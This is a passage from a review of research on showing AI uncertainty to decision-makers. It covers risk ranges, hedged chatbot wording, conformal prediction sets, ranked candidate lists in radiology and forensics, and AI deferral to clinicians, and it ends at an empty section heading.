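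The wide range becomes useful once the doctor can find out more. If a further test could identify the 50 patients with a 10% risk, she would leave them alone. She would miss five cases but avoid 45 false alarms, which is worth about as much to her as finding six more cases. In the first version there would be no low-risk group to find. A range is therefore a reason to look for more information when it crosses the threshold, but usually not when it lies entirely on one side. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the example of statins, which doctors typically prescribe when the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease exceeds 10%. A range from 30% to 95% may be acceptable there, but one from 5% to 30% may not.

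Riley and colleagues, who want prediction models to report their uncertainty, describe a case in which accounting for it reverses a decision. A man would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The model's formula puts his risk at 5.1%, but the average of all the risks compatible with the data is 4.7%, so he should decline. This is a good argument for calculating the uncertainty but a weaker one for displaying it, since the software could do the averaging and show him 4.7%.

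Gerds and Kattan argue that intervals around predicted probabilities are of limited use, mainly because they are hard to interpret. Riley and colleagues accept part of this objection and advise against showing intervals to every patient by default. But the patient groups they consulted generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were, and one member said that telling patients about this uncertainty was "ethically mandatory".

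The case for replacing a single number with a range is stronger when the evidence doesn't support any particular number. *Personalized patient care under uncertainty*, a set of cemmap lecture slides (2024), suggests that "20 to 40 percent" may be a credible answer to a patient's question. If the doctor has no grounds for preferring one value in that range to another, she has no average to compare with her threshold and needs a different rule. For each option, she could work out the most it could fall short of the other if the true risk were anywhere in the range, then choose the option with the smaller shortfall. For a yes-or-no decision, however, following this rule means acting when the middle of the range is above her threshold, so a single number would again be enough.

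### The San Francisco trial

A randomised trial at the University of California, San Francisco (NCT07457840) will test whether intervals help clinicians. According to UCSF's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, the researchers plan to recruit 100 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each will read eight invented cases of chest pain or breathlessness and use the clinical history to estimate the probability of five diagnoses. They will then see a simulated AI prediction, revise their estimates, and rank the tests and treatments they would choose.

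The trial independently varies whether the display includes a 95% confidence interval, drawn as error bars, and whether it shows the AI's own probability or an update of the clinician's estimate. *Integrating AI Predictions With Clinician Expertise*, Tundra Space's copy of the trial's registry entry, gives an example of each kind of estimate. The ordinary display might show a 68% probability of a heart attack with three reasons for it. The updating display might change "Your assessment: 45%" to "Updated assessment: 72%" without revealing the AI's own figure.

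The software produces the update by multiplying the clinician's odds by a likelihood ratio, about 3.1 in this example. This could help people like the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues, who seemed to give the AI's evidence too little weight. But it could also repeat their other mistake, which was to count shared evidence twice. In the registry's example, the reasons for the 68% are a blood marker, changes on the heart tracing, and pain spreading to the left arm. The clinician has probably already allowed for the pain, since it would normally be part of the history. The update therefore counts the pain twice unless the likelihood ratio leaves out such shared evidence.

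Half of the predictions will be deliberately misleading, and the researchers have made the intervals for these 1.5 times as wide. The margin on each side is about 12 to 15 percentage points for an accurate prediction and about 18 to 23 for a misleading one. The width is always a clue to whether the AI is wrong, whereas the usual intervals in real systems can be narrow even when the estimate is bad.

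If accuracy improves, the trial will have shown that clinicians can use an interval whose width reliably signals error, but not that the intervals on real products would help them. A lack of improvement would be stronger evidence against intervals than an improvement would be for them, because real intervals are usually less informative. However, with only eight cases, a clinician may not notice the difference in width. By a rough calculation from the researchers' assumptions, a trial of 100 clinicians is large enough to detect an average gain of about 9 points in accuracy, but would probably miss a gain of 3 or 4.

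The researchers planned to run the trial from February to December 2026, but had not begun recruiting by March and do not appear to have published any results. Until they do, much of the evidence on intervals is opinion. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025) surveyed 42 nurses about graphs with prediction intervals. One said the graphs could help her decide whether to order a urine test, the kind of decision where a range should matter. The nurses found intervals from a simpler method unclear and disliked them.

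### A chart for planning nurses' shifts

A study of hospital staff found that a common type of uncertainty chart made them less confident but no better at the task. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a prototype on 16 people at one German hospital. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who draw up shift plans, and four were registered nurses. The prototype forecasts how many nurses a ward will need and how many will be absent over the next 30 days.

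Each participant used three versions of the forecast chart. The plain version showed the forecast as a line. Another added a shaded band for the 95% prediction interval and a button that explained it. A third also compared the previous month's forecasts with what happened. Participants answered questions about the charts and rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7. The scores below run from 0 to 1, where 1 means naming all the right days and no wrong ones.

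| | Confidence | Finding days that need action | Finding days with the most uncertain absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line only | 5.00 | 0.96 | |
| Line and band | 3.94 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Line, band and past record | 4.44 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

Confidence fell by a statistically significant amount from the first version to the second. It partly recovered with the third, but that change was not statistically significant and might reflect practice, since everyone saw that version last.

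Many participants misread the band, whose width shows how uncertain the forecast is. They looked for the day on which the band was highest, and some still did so after reading the explanation. Their lower confidence seems to have come at least partly from this confusion, so it isn't clear evidence of useful caution about doubtful forecasts. The study was also a weak test of whether the band helps, because the interface already highlighted the days that needed action and participants could find them without considering uncertainty.

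A range should change the decision when someone is planning shifts. Suppose a shift is forecast to need 10 nurses, and being one nurse short is four times as bad as having one too many. The planner should keep adding nurses as long as the chance of needing the next one is above 20%. If the 95% interval runs from 8 to 12 and the possible values follow a bell curve, she should schedule 11 nurses. If it runs from 4 to 16, she should schedule 13, because a less certain forecast calls for a larger reserve. Forecast intervals can matter to financial analysts for the same reason.

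One participant said that high uncertainty about absences would lead them to plan a reserve, but another asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Rollwagen and colleagues recommend adding suggested actions to the chart. In the example, the chart could show "schedule 13", and planners could open the range to see why.

The study did not test whether the band changed which advice planners accepted. In a separate task, planners accepted or rejected six suggested shift changes, which came with or without explanations but never with a measure of uncertainty. They accepted 4.50 on average with explanations and 4.44 without. Eye tracking showed that planners given explanations looked more at the advice and less at the shift plan, so they may have relied on the explanations instead of checking.

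Other charts may work even though the band did not. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a small study by Prabhudesai and colleagues in which 17 laypeople estimated house prices and seemed to think more analytically when they saw the system's uncertainty. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the study used quantile dot plots, in which each dot stands for an equally likely outcome. A reader can count the dots above a given price instead of interpreting the width of a band.

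More detail can also hurt. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) compared four AI displays for diagnosing breast cancer. Clinicians were about 7 percentage points less accurate with the third and fourth displays than with the first, though still generally more accurate than without AI. In a related paper, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a third display added the tumour's location and probability estimates, and participants reported more stress with it. The location and probabilities were added together, so either could be responsible.

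### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim and colleagues tested hedged wording on 404 online workers in the United States. Each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory. They could use any source, including the internet. Most also saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, which the researchers had adapted from real Microsoft Copilot responses. The AI was right on four of the eight questions.

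In one experiment, participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group had no AI, and another saw AI answers without hedges. In the other two, half of the AI's answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

| | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
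| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges in the AI's answers raised people's accuracy by almost 9 percentage points compared with unhedged answers. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. Even people who saw first-person hedges did no better than people without the AI, who used their own internet searches for 93% of their answers. People who saw unhedged AI answers used their own searches for only 19%.

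The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so the results do not establish that the word "I" makes the difference. Comparing answers within each group even suggests the opposite effect. The table shows how often people answered correctly with and without a hedge in the AI's answer.

| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
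|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

People reacted more strongly to hedged answers when the hedge was impersonal than when it was in the first person. But the first-person hedge may have made people warier of the AI in general. People who saw it did better when the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge (43.6%) than people who never saw hedges (33.0%), and they were less willing to use the system again. This comparison is exploratory, so it can only suggest an explanation.

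The hedges appeared at random, so they didn't show which answers were wrong. They helped because the AI was wrong half the time. As with the probabilities shown to medical students, the same caution would do harm with a more accurate AI. A first-person hedge would stop helping once about 74% of the hedged answers were right, and an impersonal one at about 57%. A good system therefore has to hedge the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

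Language models have not been good at expressing uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which models hedged rarely and used hedging words inconsistently. In one, models stated an average confidence of 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations. In another, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. These studies date from 2023 to 2025, so newer models may do better.

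### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found no benefit from marking the less certain claims in a language model's answer to help readers decide what to check. The 192 participants were members of the public who all had a university degree and did not work in medicine. The study's design closely followed that of Kim and colleagues, with eight difficult medical questions and an AI that was right on half of them.

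One group saw no information about uncertainty, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the model's reasoning, with a score for each step. The fourth saw each word of the answer shaded according to the model's uncertainty when generating it.

| | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
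| One score | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI about 6 points more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. A plausible reason is that the shading measured the probability of each word rather than the probability that the statement was true. If "doctor" and "physician" both fit, a model can give each word a low probability even when it gives the fact itself a high one. It can also give a high probability to every word of a false statement, and readers may take the lack of shading as a sign that the statement is reliable.

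Scores for each step had a different drawback, as people who saw them did less checking. They searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no uncertainty, and clicked fewer of the links in the AI's answers. Yet they agreed with the AI no more often and were less sure of their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without outside sources. If so, it gave them false reassurance, since their accuracy did not improve.

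The experiment can't show which level of detail is best, because the displays also differed in their graphics and in how the researchers obtained the scores. They justify this by saying that each level of detail requires its own method. The comparison is still useful for choosing between whole displays.

### Would clinicians react in the same way?

Doctors read and write hedges every day, so they may respond to them differently from laypeople. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) lists 42 hedging phrases that each occurred more than ten times in one collection of reports. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) cites interviews in which clinicians wanted AI-drafted notes to be cautious by default because they "tend to hedge more in medicine". A doctor might skim past "possible pneumothorax" as routine caution, or read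 it more precisely than a layperson would.

To learn how hedged wording affects clinicians' decisions, researchers would have to add or remove hedges at random in advice to practising clinicians. The closest results in the studies discussed here concern other verbal cues. The dermatologists studied by Chanda and colleagues trusted the AI equally whether or not it labelled any of its evidence "strong". Citations had a large effect on the physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, who accepted more right advice and more wrong advice when a source seemed to support it. Clinicians can thus be very sensitive to how an answer is presented, but we can't infer from these results how they would react to "I'm not sure".

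### The same word, read differently

Readers can disagree about how much doubt a phrase expresses and about the reason for that doubt. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to describe an invasion of Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility", and later discovered that they had meant anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Kim and colleagues asked the 186 people in their hedged groups why the AI had expressed uncertainty. Most (102) thought it could not answer the question, for example because its sources conflicted, and ten thought the question was hard. A few suspected that the system was trying to seem human or avoiding liability, and someone who takes a hedge for legal caution has good reason to ignore it.

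Numbers remove disagreement about how large the stated uncertainty is, and they can also correct a misleading label. In the Dutch lung study by Ewals and colleagues, only the percentage beside the icon showed that some "high confidence" predictions were less reliable than some "low confidence" ones. But a number helps only if it is accurate and the reader uses it well. Kim and colleagues note that even experts often misinterpret numbers and error bars, and the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues used percentages poorly despite passing a quiz on what they meant.

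In the two experiments with medical questions, first-person hedges improved accuracy and a single score did not, but the hedges may have worked better simply because they expressed doubt more often. They appeared on half of all answers, while the scores came from a real model, and such models often give high scores even when they are wrong. The hedges were also hard to miss because they replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of the answer. A fair comparison of words and numbers would give people the same advice with the same degree of confidence, in words for some and as a number for others.

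Patients may hear uncertainty described only in words, whatever format the clinician sees on screen. In *A qualitative exploration of clinicians’ strategies to communicate risks to patients*, clinicians said they described uncertainty to patients verbally, and none reported using confidence intervals. They did give ranges for life expectancy in life-threatening illness, so that patients would not hold on to a fixed date.

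## Does a list of possible answers help more than one answer?

A doctor who reads "pneumothorax, 70%" knows that the advice may be wrong, but not what else the X-ray could show. A list supplies the alternatives, and its length can show how unsure the system is. In experiments with the public, lists of varying length helped more than lists of a fixed length. The evidence from practising professionals is less encouraging. Radiologists gained little from a ranked list of five diagnoses, and the order of a computer's list influenced the mistakes fingerprint examiners made.

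### How to build a prediction set

The most common way to build a prediction set is split conformal prediction. Suppose a hospital wants lists that contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time. It has records of 99 past patients whose diagnoses doctors later confirmed, and the developers kept these patients out of the training data. The developers then take three steps:

1. For each of the 99 patients, they look up the probability that the model gave to the diagnosis that proved right, and subtract it from 1. If the model gave 30% to a lung clot and the patient had one, the score is 0.70. High scores mean that the model did badly.
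2. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cut-off. (With n patients, they take the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.) Suppose it is 0.88.
3. For a new patient, they work out the score that each diagnosis would have if it were right, and list all those that do not exceed the cut-off. Here, that means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 12%.

The table applies this cut-off to three hypothetical patients with chest discomfort. Patient B has the probabilities from the example by Humpherys and Jones.

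| Diagnosis | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux or similar | 91% | 52% | 30% |
| Muscle or rib pain | 4% | 18% | 24% |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 3% | 18% | 22% |
| Clot in the lung | 1% | 8% | 14% |
| Tear in the aorta | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| **Diagnoses on the list** | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 earlier ones, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which would put her true diagnosis on the list. This chance is the same even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. A poor model gives low probabilities to many right answers, which raises the cut-off and makes the lists longer.

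### What the 90% covers

The 90% is an average over patients, and the rate for a particular kind of patient can be much lower. Suppose the lists contain the right diagnosis for 97.5% of patients under 70 but only 60% of those 70 or older. If a fifth of patients are in the older group, the overall rate is still 90%, so the guarantee holds. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes mistakenly describe the method as giving "personalized" uncertainty. With enough data, developers can aim for 90% within each of several chosen groups, but they can't guarantee it for each individual without assumptions about how the data arise.

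The average itself can also be off. With only 99 held-out patients, the rate over all future patients could easily turn out to be 85% or 95%. And if the hospital starts to treat a different mix of patients, the guarantee lapses. (A sepsis alarm in hospital use turns this weakness to advantage, by using conformal prediction to detect patients unlike those in its training data.)

More seriously for a doctor, the basic method ignores how dangerous the omitted diagnoses are. Patient B's list leaves out the lung clot and the torn aorta. If the model's probabilities are right, there is a 12% chance that she has one of them, and a doctor who considered only the listed diagnoses would overlook half of her 5.6% risk of death or cardiac arrest. Researchers have begun to make the lists account for how harmful different errors are, but a plain "90%" on a screen does not show whether the developers did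 so.

### Three experiments with the public

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested prediction sets on 450 people whom they recruited online. The participants were members of the public, and the only requirement was fluent English. Each did one of three tasks:

- naming an object in a photo that appeared for 0.22 seconds, with 20 options
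- choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, with 10 options
- saying what kind of thing a highlighted name in a sentence referred to, such as a company or an athlete, with 20 options.

The researchers randomly gave participants no help, the model's three most likely answers, or a prediction set. They built the sets to contain the right answer about as often as the three-answer lists did. Any advantage of the sets must therefore come from their length, which was shorter on average and varied with the model's uncertainty. Neither kind of list showed which answer the model ranked highest.

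| Task | Model's top answer right | Right answer among top three | Right answer in prediction set | Average length of set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

People with prediction sets were more accurate than people with three-answer lists on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotions task, for example, they scored 59.1%, compared with 55.4% for people with the lists. People with prediction sets also did better than people without help on every task, while people with three-answer lists clearly did better on only two. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

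But much of the benefit came from sets that contained only one answer, where accuracy improved most. A follow-up on the emotions task used a less efficient version of the method, which raised the average set length from 2.49 to 2.77 answers. Accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before with sets of any given length, but fewer sets contained a single answer. So people seem to have benefited largely from not seeing alternatives when the model was certain enough to leave them out.

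The experiment also had no group that saw only the model's top answer, so it can't show that a prediction set helps more than a single answer. On the emotions task, copying the model's top answer would have scored 67.2%, eight points more than people with prediction sets scored. Copying would also have scored higher on the names task. People with sets beat the model only on the objects task, where people without help beat it too.

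The wording on the screen was also a little misleading. One example read "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by three emotions, which presents the average as if it applied to each list. Cresswell and colleagues warn that it may not hold for the hard cases that produce long lists. Participants seem to have taken the figure at face value, since they chose an answer from the list 92% of the time on this task and at about the stated rate on the others. This match doesn't by itself show that they used the lists well, because choosing an answer outside a list helps only when the list omits the correct one.

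### What should a doctor do with the list?

Two patients can get the same list and need different treatment. Suppose the model gives one patient an 80% chance of reflux and a 14% chance of acute coronary syndrome, and gives another patient the reverse. With the 12% cut-off, both lists are "reflux, acute coronary syndrome". A doctor who would order tests for a 14% chance of acute coronary syndrome but start treatment at 80% can't tell from the list which to do, because it omits the probabilities.

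Hullman and colleagues argue against treating prediction sets as a ready-made decision aid, mainly because a set comes with no rule for choosing what to do. If a probability is calibrated and the doctor knows nothing that the model doesn't, she can make the best decision by comparing the probability with her threshold. With a set, she might check that her own diagnosis is in it, consider only the diagnoses in it, or treat them all as equally likely. In the example, that last approach would put both patients' chance of acute coronary syndrome at 50%, which is far too high for one and far too low for the other.

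A doctor who wants to limit the worst plausible outcome does have a clear rule. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof by Kiyani and colleagues that she should work out the worst result each possible action could have across the listed diagnoses, and choose the action whose worst result is least bad. Doctors in emergency departments may already do something close to this. Clinicians interviewed by Lu and colleagues said they would use a list to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, or to decide who should stay in hospital. But if most lists contain a frightening diagnosis, the rule will send nearly everyone for treatment.

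An alternative to a list is to show a probability for every diagnosis. Khanna and colleagues did something similar when they gave medical students two drugs with a percentage for each. But the data needed to calibrate a full set of probabilities grows exponentially with the number of possible answers, whereas a conformal guarantee needs only a modest number of held-out cases. Even calibrated probabilities aren't enough to choose a diagnosis if the doctor has examined the patient and has information that the model wasn't given.

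A list may still be useful as a reminder. Hullman and colleagues point out that someone who knew exactly how symptoms relate to diagnoses would learn nothing from a prediction set. But doctors have limited time, and the possibilities they think of may depend on which patients they saw recently. The case for lists therefore depends on whether they lead professionals to consider more than their first idea.

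### Radiologists and a list of five diagnoses

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this in a vignette study of 101 American radiologists, who averaged almost 14 years of medical experience. Each radiologist read 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and typed a diagnosis.

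The researchers randomly divided the radiologists into four groups. One worked without AI, and the other three saw advice from GPT-4 in different formats. One format was a differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. It named five diagnoses, from most to least likely, with a short justification for each. The ranges in the table show the uncertainty in each effect.

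| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to +11.8) |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | +2.5 points (−4.0 to +9.0) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (+5.3 to +19.2) |

Radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses did not do significantly better than those who worked alone, and they scored 9.7 points lower than those who saw step-by-step reasoning. There is no sign that the list helped more than a single diagnosis.

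Reading past the first of the five diagnoses could have led a radiologist to the right answer in only three of the 20 cases. The right diagnosis was first on the list in 13 cases, second in three, and missing in the other four.

When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own answer 63% of the time if Spitzer and colleagues judged its explanation correct, and 80% if they judged the explanation wrong. When the AI gave a single wrong diagnosis, the figures were 25% and 31%, respectively. When it gave step-by-step reasoning, the figure was 30%, and a wrong diagnosis never came with a correct explanation.

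One of the cases suggests why a list might make its first entry more convincing. A 59-year-old woman, blind in her right eye for years, had a mass in the eye socket and tumours in her liver. The correct diagnosis was melanoma of the eye. GPT-4 listed "metastatic carcinoma" first, called it the best fit, and did not mention melanoma. Its notes on the other four diagnoses mostly explained why each was less likely, so a reader who went through them would have found more reasons to believe the wrong answer. Another explanation, from Spitzer and colleagues, is that a list of five options looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth.

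The list may have done poorly partly because GPT-4's top diagnosis was right less often in this format than in the others. In cases where the advice was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats, radiologists with the list scored 95.8%, compared with 94.0% for step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% for a single diagnosis and 77.6% without AI. But that comparison leaves out the cases where the formats differed most, and step-by-step reasoning still did best when the researchers used all the cases and adjusted for whether the advice was right. The figures on following wrong advice also come from only a few cases, which differed between formats.

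This study also did not test conformal prediction, because the list always had five entries, however sure the model was, and came with no stated rate of containing the right answer. A list that shrank to one diagnosis in easy cases might have done better, as lists of varying length did with the public.

### Fingerprint examiners and the top of the list

Some professionals, such as fingerprint examiners, cannot work without a list. When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) compares it with a database that can hold millions of prints and returns a ranked list of the most similar ones. The examiner then decides whether any of them comes from the same finger.

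Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, tested how the order of candidates affects examiners' decisions. In a rare experiment on professionals at work, they slipped 3,680 lists of 15 candidates each into the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners. Some lists contained the matching print, which the researchers placed first, near the top, near the bottom, or last.

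The matching print's position in the list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. When examiners declared a match with the wrong person's print, that print was more likely to be near the top, even when the right print was further down the same list. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011), an earlier report on the research, adds that position mattered most when examiners spent little time on a comparison. The similarity scores the system gave the matching prints had no effect.

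Examiners have a good reason to look most carefully at the top of the list, since most real matches are there. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, consider a system that puts 95% of its matches first. They worry that examiners would pay less attention to the lower candidates or skip them. Someone who checked only the top print would save a lot of work but miss one match in 20. Dror and his co-authors moved the matches around, which made the order much less informative than it normally is, so their experiment probably exaggerates how many mistakes the order causes in daily work. It still shows that a print's position in the list affects how examiners judge it.

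### Lists of lookalikes

A computer-made list can be hard to use even when its order isn't misleading, because the software selects the wrong answers that look most like the right one. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) examines the lists that Australian passport staff check for fraud. The software compares an applicant's photo with those of existing passport holders and returns the eight most similar faces. If one of them is the applicant under another name, the application may be fraudulent.

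In the experiment, half of the lists contained an older photo of the applicant, and the faces appeared in random order. Students gave the right answer for 45% of adult applicants. Answering "not there" every time would have been right for 50%. Twenty-four passport officers who used the system at work, and averaged eight years in the job, did no better than untrained people. Seven specialist facial examiners, who had far more training, beat both groups by 20 percentage points, so practice without much training was evidently not enough.

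Adding similarity scores to such lists has had mixed effects in experiments, all with people who don't compare faces professionally. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 members of the public to compare a robber's face with three candidates, who were given scores of 98, 90 and 84 that were unrelated to their faces. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the candidate with 98 as more similar to the robber (4.2) than the one with 84 (3.2). But when asked to name the culprit, they chose the three about equally often.

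The effect on the ratings may be due to the order of the candidates rather than their scores, because the candidate with a score of 98 always appeared first. Few participants remembered the details well, so a more attentive group might have reacted more strongly. In a similar task, a false note that one candidate had committed similar crimes did change whom people accused. That candidate received 51% of the accusations, about twice as many as either of the others.

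*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) tested single pairs of faces instead of lists. People were equally accurate whether they saw the software's similarity score or only its verdict of "match" or "no match". Those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. The score may therefore be worth keeping when people compare single pairs, although nobody was as accurate as the software, which made no errors.

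The layout of a list can also affect how often people pick the wrong answer. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, copied the system used by the Italian police, which always returns 50 faces with a similarity percentage for each. They note that police officers are sometimes told to ignore the percentages. Their 180 untrained participants memorised a face and then searched for it. When the face was not on the list, people made fewer false identifications with a grid of several faces than when they saw faces one at a time or in a column of four.

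### When to hide the order

A list widens the search only if the right answer appears below the top one and the reader gets that far. In most cases, neither condition held for the radiologists. Ranking the answers misleads people when they treat the top position as a reason to stop looking, or as evidence about what they see in an image. Shuffling the list would prevent this, but it would also remove the information in the ranking.

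A radiologist who always accepted GPT-4's top diagnosis would have been right in 65% of cases. One of its top two diagnoses was right in 80% of cases. If the screen had shown only those two, in random order, she would have had to pick correctly in at least 81% of the cases where one was right to do as well. Shuffling helps only people who give the order too much weight and can judge between the diagnoses without it.

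The argument for shuffling the candidates is stronger in forensic work, because a court may treat the examiner's opinion as separate from the computer's. If the print's position at the top of the list influenced the examiner, the court would then count the computer's evidence twice. This resembles the mistake that Agarwal and colleagues found in radiologists, but here it could lead a court to convict an innocent person. According to Gibb and Riemen, the Dutch police are considering removing the scores and shuffling the candidates, but want more research first. They already have two more examiners check each apparent match without knowing the earlier conclusions.

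As a compromise, Stewart and Kukucka suggest that face recognition software hide its scores until the examiner has recorded a decision, then reveal them and log any change of mind. They also propose adding faces of people who cannot have committed the crime, such as lookalikes who died before it. If an examiner picked one of these faces, the police would know that the identification was wrong, which they rarely learn in real cases.

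## What do clinicians do when the AI declines to answer?

Even a long list of diagnoses gives a doctor something to follow. A radiologist quoted in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". A system can instead abstain, which requires scoring the reliability of each prediction and showing nothing when the score falls below a cut-off. Engineers also call this the reject option.

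Suppose an AI system and a doctor separately read the same 1,000 X-rays for pneumothorax, with these results:

| AI's confidence | X-rays | AI right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 700 | 686 (98%) | 665 (95%) |
| 80% to 95% | 200 | 176 (88%) | 170 (85%) |
| Below 80% | 100 | 60 (60%) | 75 (75%) |

If the system answers every time, it is right on 92.2% of the X-rays. With a confidence cut-off of 80%, it answers 900 and is right on 95.8% of those. With a cut-off of 95%, it answers 700 and is right on 98%. A manufacturer can therefore advertise a higher accuracy by leaving out more cases.

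The total number of correct readings matters to patients, including the doctor's. If the AI decides the cases it answers and the doctor decides the rest, the 80% cut-off gives 937 correct readings (862 from the AI and 75 from the doctor), compared with 922 for the AI alone and 910 for the doctor alone. The 95% cut-off gives only 931, because the doctor gets 200 X-rays that the AI reads slightly better than the doctor does.

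The whole gain over the AI alone comes from the doctor getting 75 of the 100 doubtful X-rays right. If she read them differently because she was told the AI had abstained, and got only 60 right, the total would fall back to 922.

### Benefits calculated from old records

Most estimates of what abstention can achieve come from simulations. Researchers take opinions that clinicians and an AI system gave separately and calculate what would have happened if the AI had left some cases to the clinicians. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* that this method assumes a clinician who knows the AI has abstained decides exactly as she would without AI. Agarwal and colleagues made the same assumption when they calculated a policy for dividing X-rays between radiologists and AI.

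CoDoC, a deferral system from Google and DeepMind, shows how large the calculated benefits can be. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an add-on to an existing AI system; *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2023. For each past patient, CoDoC requires only the AI's score, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient had the disease. From these it estimates how often the AI and the clinician are right at each score, separately for patients with and without the disease. It smooths the estimates because cancers are rare in screening, and a few chance results could otherwise set the cut-offs. It then lets the AI decide at scores where the AI does better, typically the very low and very high ones, and sends the cases in between to a clinician. The developers choose how heavily to weigh a missed disease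 against a false alarm.

Researchers tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women who had breast screening in England between 2012 and 2015. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there, with a third opinion if necessary. One version of CoDoC sent doubtful cases through this process and let the AI decide the others.

| | Usual process | With CoDoC |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 67.6% | 68.3% |
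| False alarms among women without cancer | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| Human readings per woman | 2.1 | 0.7 |

Deferral did not always help. In tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved on three of five commercial AI systems. The other two were the most accurate, and the researchers showed that no deferral rule based on the AI's score could have improved them much, even one fitted to the test data. Abstaining helps only if the human is more accurate than the AI at some scores.

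All of these results rely on opinions taken from existing records. The radiologists in England had given theirs years earlier, during ordinary screening. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, call the research "purely theoretical". In a clinic that used CoDoC, radiologists would see mainly the doubtful mammograms, would know why they were seeing them, and would probably find cancer more often than they were used to. Any of these differences could change how they read the images.

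### A test with 259 clinicians

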